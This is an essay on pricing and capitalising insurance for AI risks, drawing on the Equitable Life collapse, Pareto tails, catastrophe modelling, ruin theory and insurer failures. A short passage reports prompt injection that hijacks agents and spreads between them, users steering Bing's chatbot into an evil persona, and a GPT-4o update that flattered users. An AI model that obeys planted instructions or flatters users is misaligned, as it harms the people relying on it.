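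An official review by the retired judge Sir John Chadwick estimated that policyholders had lost £4 billion to £4.8 billion compared with what they would have had from another insurer. In 2010 the government agreed to compensate in full those already drawing with-profits annuities. It limited payments to everyone else to £775 million, or 22.4% of their losses. By September 2015 it had paid just over £1 billion to about 915,000 people.

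### Four errors and their remedies

The Equitable made several separate mistakes, and correcting any one of them would have helped only so far.

Charging for the guarantee would have brought in money and might have discouraged the society from selling so much of it. But a price that is fair on average falls far short when every guarantee becomes expensive at once, as the example of 100,000 policies shows. The society would also have needed capital or a hedge, an investment that gains value when the guarantee costs more.

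**A defence that depended on a court.** A reserve of £100 million made sense only if the society was certain to win. Had the directors put the chance of losing at 20%, the expected cost would have been:

0.8 × £100 million + 0.2 × £1,500 million = £380 million

Even £380 million would have been far too little if the society lost the court case. The directors could have tried to buy out the guarantees before the case. Their successors tried this in 2002, when the society was too weak to offer much.

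Valuation rules hid the gap in Equitable's finances. At the end of 1997 the society reported £1.28 billion more than the minimum capital it needed. If it had included the £1.6 billion liability that it reported a year later, before reinsurance, it would have been about £300 million short. Interest rates fell in 1998, so the liability at the end of 1997 was probably somewhat smaller. Better rules would have exposed the weakness sooner, while there was still time to cut bonuses gradually, but the society would still have had to pay for the guarantees.

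Ranson set the business strategy and certified the reserves, so management was checking its own work. An outside actuary could have asked what would happen if the society lost in court, although management would still have been free to ignore the answer.

### Indemnities and long promises from AI companies

AI developers make some promises that work like options. They usually cap their liability at about a year's fees, and the main exception is the indemnity that several of them give customers against infringement claims. A customer calls on the indemnity only when it costs the developer money, and a single court ruling could make a developer liable to many customers at once.

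Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, each paying $60,000 a year. For ordinary claims, the cap limits its exposure to $600 million, even if every customer suffers a loss. Then suppose a court rules that the model's output infringes copyright, and rights holders sue 5% of the customers for $2 million each, including legal costs. The developer owes $1 billion. If the court rules the other way, the developer owes little more than lawyers' fees.

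If the chance of losing is 10%, the indemnity has an expected cost of $100 million, or $10,000 per customer. The developer would probably book nothing for it, since US accounting rules do not treat a loss with a 10% chance as probable. Its accounts would then understate the cost of the promise, much as the Equitable's did. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement gives little idea of what such promises cost, since it concerned books that the company itself had copied.

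If a developer goes bankrupt, customers who hold these indemnities may have to pay infringement claims themselves or turn to their own insurers. An insurer that discounts premiums for clients who hold indemnities from the same developer could lose all of that protection at once.

Long service contracts could expose vendors to a similar risk. Suppose a vendor promises to process any number of hospital records for ten years at 50 cents each. The promise looks safe while computing costs are falling. If a new law requires a person to check every record at a cost of $2, the vendor loses at least $1.50 on each. Hospitals would also have a reason to send more records, just as the Equitable's policyholders could add money on the old terms. The vendor could protect itself by limiting the volume and reserving the right to raise the price if the law changes.

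### A risk that banks would take over

The comparison fails when a company tries to get rid of the risk. By 1990, according to Boyle and Hardy, the models needed to value annuity guarantees were public, and insurers could hedge part of the cost with *swaptions*, which are options on contracts that exchange a variable interest rate for a fixed one. A swaption with a fixed rate of 7% becomes valuable when the market rate drops to 5%, at about the time the guarantees become expensive. The insurer Scottish Widows bought similar protection from the bank Morgan Stanley.

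Swaptions appeared only in the late 1980s, as the Equitable was ending its guarantees, but the society still had several years to buy them before market rates fell below the guaranteed ones in 1993. They would have been an incomplete hedge, because the society would have needed more of them as share prices rose, and they would not have covered the cost of longer lives. The society could have avoided that cost from the start by guaranteeing only the interest rate and using up-to-date death rates when each customer retired.

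An AI developer has no comparable hedge for a copyright ruling, because no widely traded asset rises in value when courts become more favourable to authors. It can hold capital, try to buy insurance, or reduce the number of people who might sue by paying publishers for licences. The risk is also harder to estimate. Headdon could calculate a worst case from policy records and annuity rates, whereas a developer can't easily tell how much of its customers' output might infringe someone's rights.

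A developer with yearly contracts can narrow its indemnity at the next renewal, whereas the Equitable could not withdraw guarantees it had already sold. The developer may still have to cover claims over anything its customers produced under the old terms.

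## Very large losses and losses that strike many policies at once

A single court ruling raised the cost of thousands of Equitable policies on the same day. A fault in an AI model shared by an insurer's clients could likewise cause losses on many policies at once. AI could also cause one loss far larger than any before it. Both possibilities make the average loss hard to calculate.

### When the average depends on the largest loss

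Actuaries often describe very large losses with the *Pareto distribution*, which needs only a minimum loss, m, and a *tail index*, α. The chance that a loss exceeds an amount x is:

(m ÷ x)^α

If the minimum loss (m) is $1 million and the index (α) is 1, one loss in 10 exceeds $10 million, one in 100 exceeds $100 million and one in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion. A lower index makes huge losses more common. The mean loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1) if the index is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

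| Tail index | Losses above $100 million | Mean loss | Mean payment with a $10 million limit | Mean payment with a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $3 million | $2.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | $11 million | $3.1 million | $6.0 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | $3.3 million | $7.9 million |
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | Infinite | $3.9 million | $15.9 million |

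At a tail index of 1, every tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the mean, because losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. Losses between $10 million and $100 million add $2.3 million, losses between $100 million and $1 billion add another $2.3 million, and so on without limit, which makes the mean infinite. Real losses have a maximum, so an infinite mean in the model is a sign that the real average depends on the largest possible loss.

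A policy limit gives the insurer a definite end point. At an index of 1 and a limit of $1 billion, the expected payment per loss is:

$1 million × (1 + ln 1,000) ≈ $7.9 million

With a $10 million limit, the insurer hardly needs to know the index, because its expected payment stays between $2.4 million and $3.9 million in every row. The client or the victims bear any loss above the limit.

To estimate the index, an actuary divides the number of losses by the sum of ln(loss ÷ minimum). Suppose 100 losses above $1 million give an estimate of 1.3, which implies a mean of $4.3 million. The 95% range for the index runs from about 1.06 to 1.57, so the mean could be anywhere from $2.8 million to $18 million. With ten losses and the same estimate, the range would run from 0.6 to 2.2, and the insurer could not tell whether the mean was finite.

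Public AI losses are also a skewed sample. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by the cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube, includes four AI incidents with a known cost above $1 million. Cruise paid $8 million to $12 million after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, fraudsters took $25.6 million from Arup, a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash, and Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement. The formula gives these four an index of about 0.2, which would make billion-dollar losses common. Laux and colleagues chose well-known cases to illustrate types of failure, so the index mostly reflects which losses become well known.

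The index may also be falling. Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents have become more serious as a result, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

### Why many clients could suffer losses together

Suppose each firm in the pool of 1,000 still has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, but half of that chance now comes from a shared AI model. Once in a hundred years, on average, the model fails and causes losses at 500 firms. The insurer still expects ten losses a year, five from ordinary causes and five (0.01 × 500) from the model. In a typical year it sees about five losses and appears to be overcharging. In a year when the model fails, the insurer owes about $505 million and has collected $14.5 million in premiums.

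AI has several sources of accumulation, in which one event causes losses on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues point to three cloud companies that provide roughly 60% of the computing for AI agents, in addition to the three companies whose models are behind most deployments. An update to a model can also reach all its users at about the same time. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later after users complained that the model flattered them and could reinforce delusions.

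Clients can also lose access to a model altogether. Laux and colleagues report that the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, after it had been available for three days. It returned on 1 July after weeks of negotiation. Most firms that build applications on these models keep a backup from another provider, according to Trout and colleagues, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup is less useful when the main model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because the firm has no reason to switch.

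Some weaknesses affect models from every provider. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions in a document or message can hijack an agent and make it pass them on to other agents. They have also found flaws in the software that most agents use to connect to outside tools. No attack of this kind has yet caused a major loss, partly because developers fix such flaws quickly.

Agents may also amplify one another's mistakes. In early 2023 users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. When the chatbot searched the web, it found those posts, which made the character easier to bring out again. Similar loops among trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study full-time how interacting agents fail.

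Losses can rise together even when no model has failed. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, and once attackers have a similar model, the risk rises on every cyber policy. A court ruling can likewise raise the risk across liability policies. Trout and colleagues note that the American liability market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly.

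To measure its accumulation, an insurer has to know which clients depend on which suppliers. Laux and colleagues explain that an external scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show what for. A firm that uses the model to draft advertisements and one that lets it pay suppliers may look the same in the scan.

### How catastrophe models work

Property insurers faced a similar problem with hurricanes, which are rare and damage thousands of buildings at once. A few decades of claims are too short a record, so insurers use simulations:

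1. Modellers generate thousands of possible storms from weather records and physics, and give each a yearly probability.
2. For each storm, they calculate the wind speed at every insured building.
3. They estimate the damage from the wind speed and the type of building.
4. They apply each policy's deductible and limit, then add up what the insurer would pay.

The result is a long list of events. This one has only three, with invented figures.

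| Event | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Severe storm | 1% | $400 million | $4 million |
| Extreme storm | 0.2% | $2 billion | $4 million |

The last column adds up to an average loss of $10 million a year, which the insurer needs to collect in premiums. The list also shows that the chance of losing $400 million or more in a year is about 1.2%, so the insurer can expect a loss that large about once a century. Insurers call a figure like this $400 million the *probable maximum loss*.

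The modelling firm Verisk estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide, up $19 billion from its previous estimate (Howard, 2026, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*).

Cyber catastrophe models simulate events such as a long cloud outage instead of storms, and use a map of shared suppliers instead of a map of buildings. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) describes a study by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that estimated the frequency and cost of 23 such events. In the study, lost business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider. The frequencies are the least reliable estimates, because modellers have only a handful of large cyber events to work from, compared with more than a century of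 hurricane records.

Published cyber scenarios also measure different things. One American estimate from 2023 put the 1-in-250-year insured loss at $30 billion. The same year, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that an attack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion (Infosecurity Magazine), so the weights must strongly favour the milder ones. Insurance would pay for little of the $3.5 trillion, since all cyber premiums for 2022 came to about $9.2 billion (Carrier Management, 2023).

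### AI scenarios so far

Insurers have begun to write scenarios for AI, but several of the main ones have no dollar figures. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's, lists possible losses by type of policy, such as an AI-controlled water system that makes people ill. Members rated the potential impact in words in the association's survey. They saw considerable potential for losses in professional services, but rated the accident and health scenario "low" and the product recall scenario "minimal".

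Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six categories, from copyright disputes to failures of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on). They describe how each could lead to claims, but give no frequencies or costs.

Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years, if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. They base this estimate on an analogy with cyber scenarios and the aftermath of the September 2001 terrorist attacks, without specifying what goes wrong or how likely it is. They want modelling firms to produce full AI scenarios, with the losses to expect once in 100 years and once in 250 years.

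*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends building such a model with *copulas*, formulas that link separate risks so that their worst outcomes tend to coincide. The modeller has to choose how strong the link is, but there are no AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. According to the paper, the only option is to estimate it from cloud outages, faulty model releases and attacks on widely used software.

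### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe that were once new to them. The main measure is the *loss ratio*, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and a ratio below 40% suggests that they charged too much. The paper gives loss ratios only for cyber insurance.

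| Risk | Insured losses | How the pricing turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks and outages | WannaCry, $60 million, and NotPetya, $3 billion (both 2017); CrowdStrike, $400 million to $1.5 billion (2024) | Loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, then a sharp rise in 2020 and 2021 |
| Pandemics | No total given | Life insurers coped with COVID-19; insurers of business interruption lost heavily |
| Nuclear accidents | No total given | Profitable, with frequency estimates that later proved better than the government's |
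| Terrorism | $32.5 billion from the attacks of September 2001, out of about $80 billion of damage | No charge before 2001; the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold |

Trout concludes that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when unsure of the odds, but fail badly on risks they have not considered. The record supports the second claim better than the first.

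The 2017 cyber figure looks better than it should because it leaves out a large part of the loss from NotPetya. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the attack under its property policies, as silent cover, so this loss did not appear in the cyber insurers' accounts.

Trout attributes the rise in cyber losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers. The loss ratio later recovered, but the Casualty Actuarial Society reports that ransomware cost insurers $500 million in 2019 and $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025, when remote work was no longer new. Some of that growth reflects a larger market. Still, insurers seem to have restored their profits mainly by raising prices sharply. This shows that they could correct a mistake quickly, but not that they had priced the risk well initially.

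The nuclear record is stronger because later accidents supported the insurers' estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. The insurers never published it, but a 1981 study inferred it from their premiums. In a simplified version of the calculation, an insurer that charges $250,000 a year for $100 million of cover breaks even, before expenses, if a total loss happens once in 400 years. Even so, the American nuclear insurance pool has hardly raised its maximum cover in real terms since 1957.

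Low limits make any pricing record look better. The Pareto table shows that an insurer with a $10 million limit could badly misjudge the tail index and still charge roughly the right premium. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers' profits are partly due to exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. A short record also makes pricing look better, because an event that happens once a century has a 90% chance of not happening in a given ten years. An insurer that charged nothing for that event would probably still report good results for the decade.

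Recognised and unrecognised risks are easier to distinguish after a loss. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, so insurers knew about terrorism, but they had not imagined an attack on the scale of September 11. Life insurers had planned for pandemics for years before Covid-19, while many business interruption insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics and then lost in court.

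A more practical test is whether the insurer named the risk in the policy and charged for it. Life and nuclear insurers had done so, but terrorism insurers had not. Most AI cover fails this test. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover, meaning that the policies neither named nor excluded the risk.

### Whether unknown odds can have a price

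Gen Re argues that no probability is defensible for some AI losses, such as those in its example of a poisoned coding assistant. A model can still produce a figure, but that figure comes from the modeller's assumption. Following Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, Gen Re therefore wants insurers to control such losses through the policy wording, which can cap them whatever their probability.

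Trout answers a similar objection by arguing that even crude prices are useful. An insurer can charge more to larger firms and to those in riskier industries, which helps keep claims in line with premiums and gives AI companies a reason to limit risky activity. Underwriters of terrorism cover take a similar view of their models, which they distrust but consider better than nothing. An insurer that covers a risk without charging for it in effect treats its probability as zero, and few would defend that estimate for AI.

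The reply is convincing for silent cover, where the insurer already bears the loss. It is a weaker reason to sell new cover, because an insurer that excludes the risk collects no premium for it but also owes no claims.

The two positions are easier to combine than they appear. In Gen Re's example, 4,000 clients use the assistant, each with a $2 million limit, and the average premium is $15,000. Gen Re suggests a lower limit of $100,000 for losses from shared software. The table shows the expected yearly cost per client under each limit, if every affected client claimed the full amount.

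| Assumed frequency | With the $2 million limit | With the $100,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Once in 200 years | $10,000 | $500 |

If two actuaries disagree tenfold about the odds, their charges per client differ by $90,000 under the first limit but only $4,500 under the second. Ordinary claims cost $5,000 per client, so under the second limit the insurer could add the higher charge and still stay within the $15,000 premium, before expenses. A rough price is workable once the policy wording caps the loss. But the cap cuts the insurer's maximum payment from $8 billion to $400 million, and the clients could have to bear the other $7.6 billion.

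Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks up to a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that limit. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. At 6% to 10%, an insurer breaks even, before expenses, if the developer uses up the whole limit once every 10 to 17 years. Insurers may expect such losses less often than that, because the price also includes a charge for uncertainty.

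### How much private insurers could pay

Trout expects private insurers to stop offering cover if the law requires each developer to carry much more than $500 million. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay total losses in the "low tens of billions" across all the policies a catastrophe affects, but with strain. They think larger losses would be almost uninsurable without governments.

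Losses from the attacks of September 2001 were at about that level. Insurers paid the claims, but then excluded terrorism or charged so much to cover it that airlines and builders could not get the insurance their lenders required. Construction projects stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground until governments intervened.

Natural catastrophes cost insurers several times as much in an average year, so a shortage of money is only part of the explanation. Those losses come from many separate storms, floods and earthquakes around the world, and insurers have had decades to test their models against them. A single AI failure could produce claims at once in every country where clients use the model.

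## How much capital keeps an insurer solvent

A single AI failure could cost an insurer many times its yearly premiums, and capital has to cover whatever premiums and reserves do not. Shareholders expect a return on that capital every year, so an insurer wants to hold only as much as it needs to stay solvent.

### The chance of ever running out of money

In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg laid the foundations of *ruin theory*. It describes an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays losses that arrive at random. The insurer is ruined when its capital falls below zero.

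The pool of 1,000 firms expects ten losses a year, averaging $1 million each. After expenses it has $11.5 million a year for claims, a margin of 15%. Suppose that small losses are common and large ones progressively rarer (an exponential distribution). With capital in millions of dollars, the chance of eventual ruin is:

(1 ÷ 1.15) × e^(−0.15 × capital ÷ 1.15)

| Starting capital | Chance of ruin with a 15% margin | Chance of ruin with a 30% margin |
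|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 77% |
| $10 million | 24% | 8% |
| $20 million | 6% | 0.8% |
| $40 million | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

An insurer that charges no margin above expected losses will eventually become insolvent, however much capital it starts with. Underestimating losses can have the same effect. If premiums assume a 1% chance of loss but the true chance is 1.2%, the pool collects $11.5 million a year and pays out an average of $12 million, so extra capital only delays insolvency.

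### Surviving a 1-in-200 year

Ruin theory assumes that an insurer keeps all its profits and that its business never changes. Regulators use a shorter horizon. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers since 2016, requires them to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. An insurer that holds exactly the required capital should have a 1-in-200 chance of running out of money that year.

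If losses among the 1,000 firms are independent and cost exactly $1 million each, an estimate from the standard deviation gives a 1-in-200 loss of about $18 million. An exact calculation gives $19 million. Premiums cover $11.5 million of the $19 million, so the insurer needs about $7.5 million of capital.

American regulators use a formula called *risk-based capital*, which sets a charge for each type of risk, such as falling investment values or inadequate reserves. It squares most of the charges, adds the squares and takes the square root. Charges of $30 million and $40 million therefore combine to $50 million instead of $70 million, on the assumption that the two risks are unlikely to go wrong together. Regulators compare the insurer's capital with half the final total. An insurer with less than 200% of that benchmark normally has to submit a recovery plan, and below 70% the regulator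 must take control.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *RBC Ratios and Impairment Risk* (2026) compared risk-based capital (RBC) ratios with insurer failures from 2011 to 2023 and found little relationship across all insurers. The relationship was clearer after the researchers excluded very small insurers and those with extremely high ratios. In that sample, a property and casualty insurer with a ratio of 300% had an estimated 14% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% at a ratio of 500% and 1% at 700%. The researchers chose the sample partly because it fit closely, so the relationship may look stronger than it is. Even so, an insurer could be well above the level at which regulators step in and still be in danger.

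### When every firm loses at once

Now suppose the 1,000 firms lose money only when a model they all use fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion to survive a 1-in-200 year.

If shareholders want an 8% return, the capital costs about $600 a year per firm for independent losses and about $79,000 for the shared failure, which is nearly eight times the expected loss. So even an insurer that knows the odds exactly may be unable to offer an affordable price.

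The 99.5% standard can also miss the danger completely. If the shared failure has a 0.4% chance each year, it causes no loss in 99.6% of years, so the loss at the 99.5% level is zero. *Expected shortfall* avoids this problem by averaging the losses in the worst 0.5% of years. The model fails in four-fifths of those years, so the average is $800 million.

| How losses occur | Expected loss a year | 99.5% measure | Expected shortfall |
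|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% chance for each firm | $10 million | $19 million | $20 million |
| All together, 1% chance | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| All together, 0.4% chance | $4 million | Zero | $800 million |

Switzerland's solvency rules use expected shortfall but average over the worst 1% of years, which would give $400 million here. Neither amount would cover the full $1 billion loss if the model failed. Expected shortfall also depends on the estimated frequency of failure. If an actuary puts the annual chance at 0.04% instead of 0.4%, the $800 million figure drops to $80 million, and AI insurers have no data to show which estimate is right. They can at least ask what they would owe if the failure happened, whatever its probability.

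### From the Albert to Hurricane Andrew

Early insolvency controls relied mainly on publicity. Britain's Albert Life Assurance Company had more than 20,000 policyholders when it collapsed in 1869. The Spectator reported that the Albert's late manager, Kirby, had been entitled to 5% of all new premiums. Buying another life office increased his income but left the Albert with that office's liabilities, so the company took over one weak office after another.

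The Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870 required new life offices to deposit £20,000 and all offices to publish accounts and regular actuarial valuations. Offices could still choose their own premiums and reserving methods. According to Hansard, a member named Barnett objected that a deposit of this size "would never save a company from ruin".

The deposit may have affected competition more than solvency. *A Sacred Trust for the Future* (Rawlings, 2018) notes that only six new offices opened in the Act's first 13 years. Booth (2011), in *‘Freedom with Publicity’*, also thinks the rules probably kept newcomers out.

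Published accounts are a poor guide to solvency when insurers have misjudged the largest possible loss. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused about $15 billion of insured losses, mostly in Florida, and bankrupted several insurers. Many insurers had based their loss estimates on recent decades, when few severe hurricanes struck the state and far fewer people lived on its coast. After Andrew, insurers relied much more on simulated storms.

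### HIH and Independent

In June 2000 the Australian insurer HIH reported assets of A$8.3 billion and liabilities of A$7.4 billion. If its true liabilities were about 12% higher than reported, it had no capital left. It went into provisional liquidation in March 2001, and by August the estimated shortfall was between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*.

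A public inquiry concluded that HIH failed mainly because it had not provided properly for future claims. The Independent quotes the inquiry's explanation of where the money had gone: "in the main the money was never there". HIH had charged too little and was using new premiums to pay old claims. In January 2001 a joint venture with the insurer Allianz began holding some of those premiums in trust, and HIH soon ran short of cash.

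When HIH's majority shareholder sold its stake in 1998, the public sale document included a table that showed past under-reserving, yet investors applied for more shares than were on offer. The rating agency Standard & Poor's still gave HIH an A– in October 2000.

The British insurer Independent failed three months after HIH. Insurance Journal reports that the liquidators found £62 million of claims that had never reached the company's accounting systems. According to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, Independent's chief executive knew that reserves were significantly understated and misled the company's outside actuaries. A capital test would have helped little, because it starts from the reserves a company reports.

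Australia responded with higher minimum capital and closer supervision. In Britain, the Equitable's collapse had exposed the weakness of valuing guarantees at a single assumed interest rate. From the end of 2004, large with-profits insurers had to produce a "realistic" valuation that included the likely cost of guarantees and future bonuses. In the earlier example of 100,000 guaranteed policies, the guarantees cost nothing when valued at the 12% market rate and £37.5 million in a realistic valuation, while the 99.5% standard requires the full £375 million.

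### What studies of failed insurers found

Inadequate reserves are the cause cited most often in older American studies of insurer insolvency. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) cites two surveys of regulators, who named under-reserving in 58% of insolvencies with an identifiable cause from 1969 to 1987 and 62% from 1988 to 1990. PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004) reports that AM Best attributed 37.2% of 562 failures to inadequate reserves or prices.

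European supervisors blamed reserves less often. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018), a study by the EU's insurance authority, covers 180 insurers that failed or nearly failed between 1999 and 2016. Supervisors picked under-reserving as the key problem in only 15% of cases, though it was the most common one among non-life insurers. Many instead chose incompetent management or poor internal controls, either of which can lead to weak reserves.

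When AM Best reviewed American insurer failures from 2000 to 2024, catastrophes were the most common identified cause, with 39 cases, followed by actual or alleged fraud with 25. An AM Best analyst had earlier told Carrier Management (2013) that catastrophe losses had never been among the top five causes of insurer failure since 1969. The review identified specific causes for only 115 of 433 failures, and it may overstate the share caused by catastrophes because a hurricane is easier to identify than years of low reserves. An AI insurer has reason to prepare for both catastrophes and low reserves, since its claims could arrive all at once or slowly.

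### Who pays after a failure

Every American state has a *guaranty fund* that pays claims against failed insurers, often up to $300,000 per claim. Most funds raise the money after a failure by charging the remaining insurers. Those insurers usually recover much of this money through higher premiums or tax credits, so other policyholders and taxpayers bear part of the cost.

The protection has gaps that matter for AI. Many states exclude claims by large companies, and almost none cover *surplus lines* insurers, which specialise in risks that ordinary insurers avoid. A firm that buys AI cover from one could become an ordinary creditor if the insurer fails. Creditors of Independent waited nearly twenty years for the company to be wound up, and PwC's *Independent Insurance Company Limited (in Provisional Liquidation)* lists a final dividend of 14.47%.

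Australia had no such scheme for HIH's policyholders, so the government supported many of them with public money. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* explains that earlier governments had worried a scheme would create moral hazard, since customers with guaranteed cover have less reason to avoid a weak insurer. The rescue weakened that argument because people now expected the government to help policyholders even without a scheme. Australia introduced a permanent scheme in 2008.

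### Why the lowest estimate wins

Suppose five insurers compete to cover the 1,000 firms. The true expected loss is $10,000 per firm, and the insurers' estimates are right on average, with a typical error of 20%. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $7,700. If that insurer adds the usual $4,500 for expenses and uncertainty, it charges $12,200 and wins the business. Its real costs, including expenses, are $13,000 per firm, so it will lose an average of $800 on each.

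Economists call this the *winner's curse*. It gets worse as uncertainty grows or more insurers compete.

| Typical error | Lowest of two estimates | Lowest of five | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,700 | $9,400 | $9,200 |
| 20% | $8,900 | $7,700 | $6,900 |
| 50% | $7,200 | $4,200 | $2,300 |

An insurer may win a policy only because it underestimated the losses. It can protect itself against this winner's curse by bidding higher, but it will then sell fewer policies. The curse is weaker if buyers care about service as well as price. It is also weaker if every insurer uses the same tests or the same outside model, because their estimates will be similar, but then the whole market may charge too little.

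An optimistic assumption about customers can win business in the same way. *The failure metric* (Leas, 2026) describes American life policies whose premiums stayed level for a term and then jumped. Insurers might expect a return of 2% during the term, but 10% once they counted profits from customers who stayed afterwards. When premiums rose as much as eightfold, only 2% to 5% of customers stayed, and they died at much higher rates than expected.

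### Why premiums and reserves move in cycles

Competition pushes prices down until losses become obvious. Insurers then raise prices or withdraw, profits recover, and new capital enters and pushes prices down again. Claims that take years to arrive make these swings larger, because nobody knows at first whether a price was too low.

Reserves can hide underpricing for a while. Suppose an insurer charges $100 for a policy and correctly expects to pay $60 in claims. A competitor appears, and the insurer cuts the price to $80 but still assumes claims will be 60% of premiums. It now reserves $48 per policy, although expected claims are still $60. Its profit margin looks unchanged until the claims come in, and then the insurer has to raise its reserves for several years of business at once.

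American insurers went through this after a period of low prices in the late 1990s. In 2002 they added $23.1 billion to their reserves for earlier years, and 30 companies accounted for about 80% of that increase. The American Academy of Actuaries found that nine of the 30 would have been insolvent at the end of 2001 if they had booked the true cost of their claims. One company's risk-based capital ratio dropped from 486% to 114% in a year. In 2007, after prices had risen, insurers released $8.3 billion from reserves that had proved too high.

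Most of the 30 companies survived, partly because their claims took years to fall due, which gave them time to raise prices or find new capital. Slow claims make losses harder to see, but an insurer can survive those losses more easily as long as new customers keep paying enough.

Woleben and Zawacki draw a worrying comparison with the early 2000s. In 2025, American property insurers' losses fell to 50.1% of premiums, 20 percentage points lower than in 2022. But losses for liability and similar lines, the group to which AI liability belongs, rose slightly to 66.7% of premiums.

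### A specialist AI insurer

The 36 American property and casualty insurers that became insolvent between 2005 and 2009 were generally small, fairly new, or concentrated in one state or type of insurance. A start-up that sells only AI cover would probably fit that description. It would also be exposed to the winner's curse, because its rivals' estimates would differ widely.

Fast growth could hide underpricing for years. Suppose a specialist insurer collects $10 million in premiums in its first year and doubles that amount every year. Claims on each year's policies total 130% of premiums and fall due three years later. The table ignores expenses and investment income.

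| Year | Premiums | Claims paid | Cash at year-end | Claims still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 0 | $10 million | $13 million |
| 2 | $20 million | 0 | $30 million | $39 million |
| 3 | $40 million | 0 | $70 million | $91 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $13 million | $137 million | $182 million |

The insurer has more cash every year, yet by the end of the fourth year it owes $45 million more than it has. Only an accurate reserve would show this, and the insurer has just begun to pay the claims it would use to estimate one.

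A shared failure could end the business much sooner. If the specialist has $50 million of capital and insures the pool of 1,000 firms, and a model fails at 500 of them, it would have about $61.5 million to pay $505 million in claims. Policyholders would receive roughly 12 cents on the dollar. The specialist can buy reinsurance, but the reinsurer may have sold the same protection to other insurers whose clients use that model. A large insurer with other lines of business has more capital to absorb the loss, as long as it limits how much AI cover it sells.

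### Developers that cover their own losses

A developer can pay claims from its own funds instead of buying insurance, as Anthropic is doing with its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This avoids paying for an insurer's expenses and profit, and works well for frequent, small losses. But a developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss needs the whole $1 billion if the loss occurs, although its expected loss is only $10 million a year.

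The developer may also have spent the money by then, on chips or staff, since accounting rules seldom require it to set money aside for claims nobody has made. It can instead create a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns and a regulator supervises. The captive keeps the money separate but has only one client, so it still needs close to $1 billion.

Several developers could share the risk through a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 billion loss in a given year, the chance that two or more suffer one in the same year is about 1 in 1,000, so they could share a $1 billion fund, contributing $200 million each. But if one court ruling or type of attack hit all five, they would need $5 billion.

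Trout and colleagues favour a mutual, partly because its members would have a reason to police one another, as American nuclear operators do. They also suggest *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The money is already there, so it is available even if markets crash, but it is expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

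### If share prices fell at the same time

An AI catastrophe could reduce the value of insurers' assets while increasing their liabilities. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's release. A loss of confidence in AI would therefore affect even the investments of insurers that had sold no AI cover.

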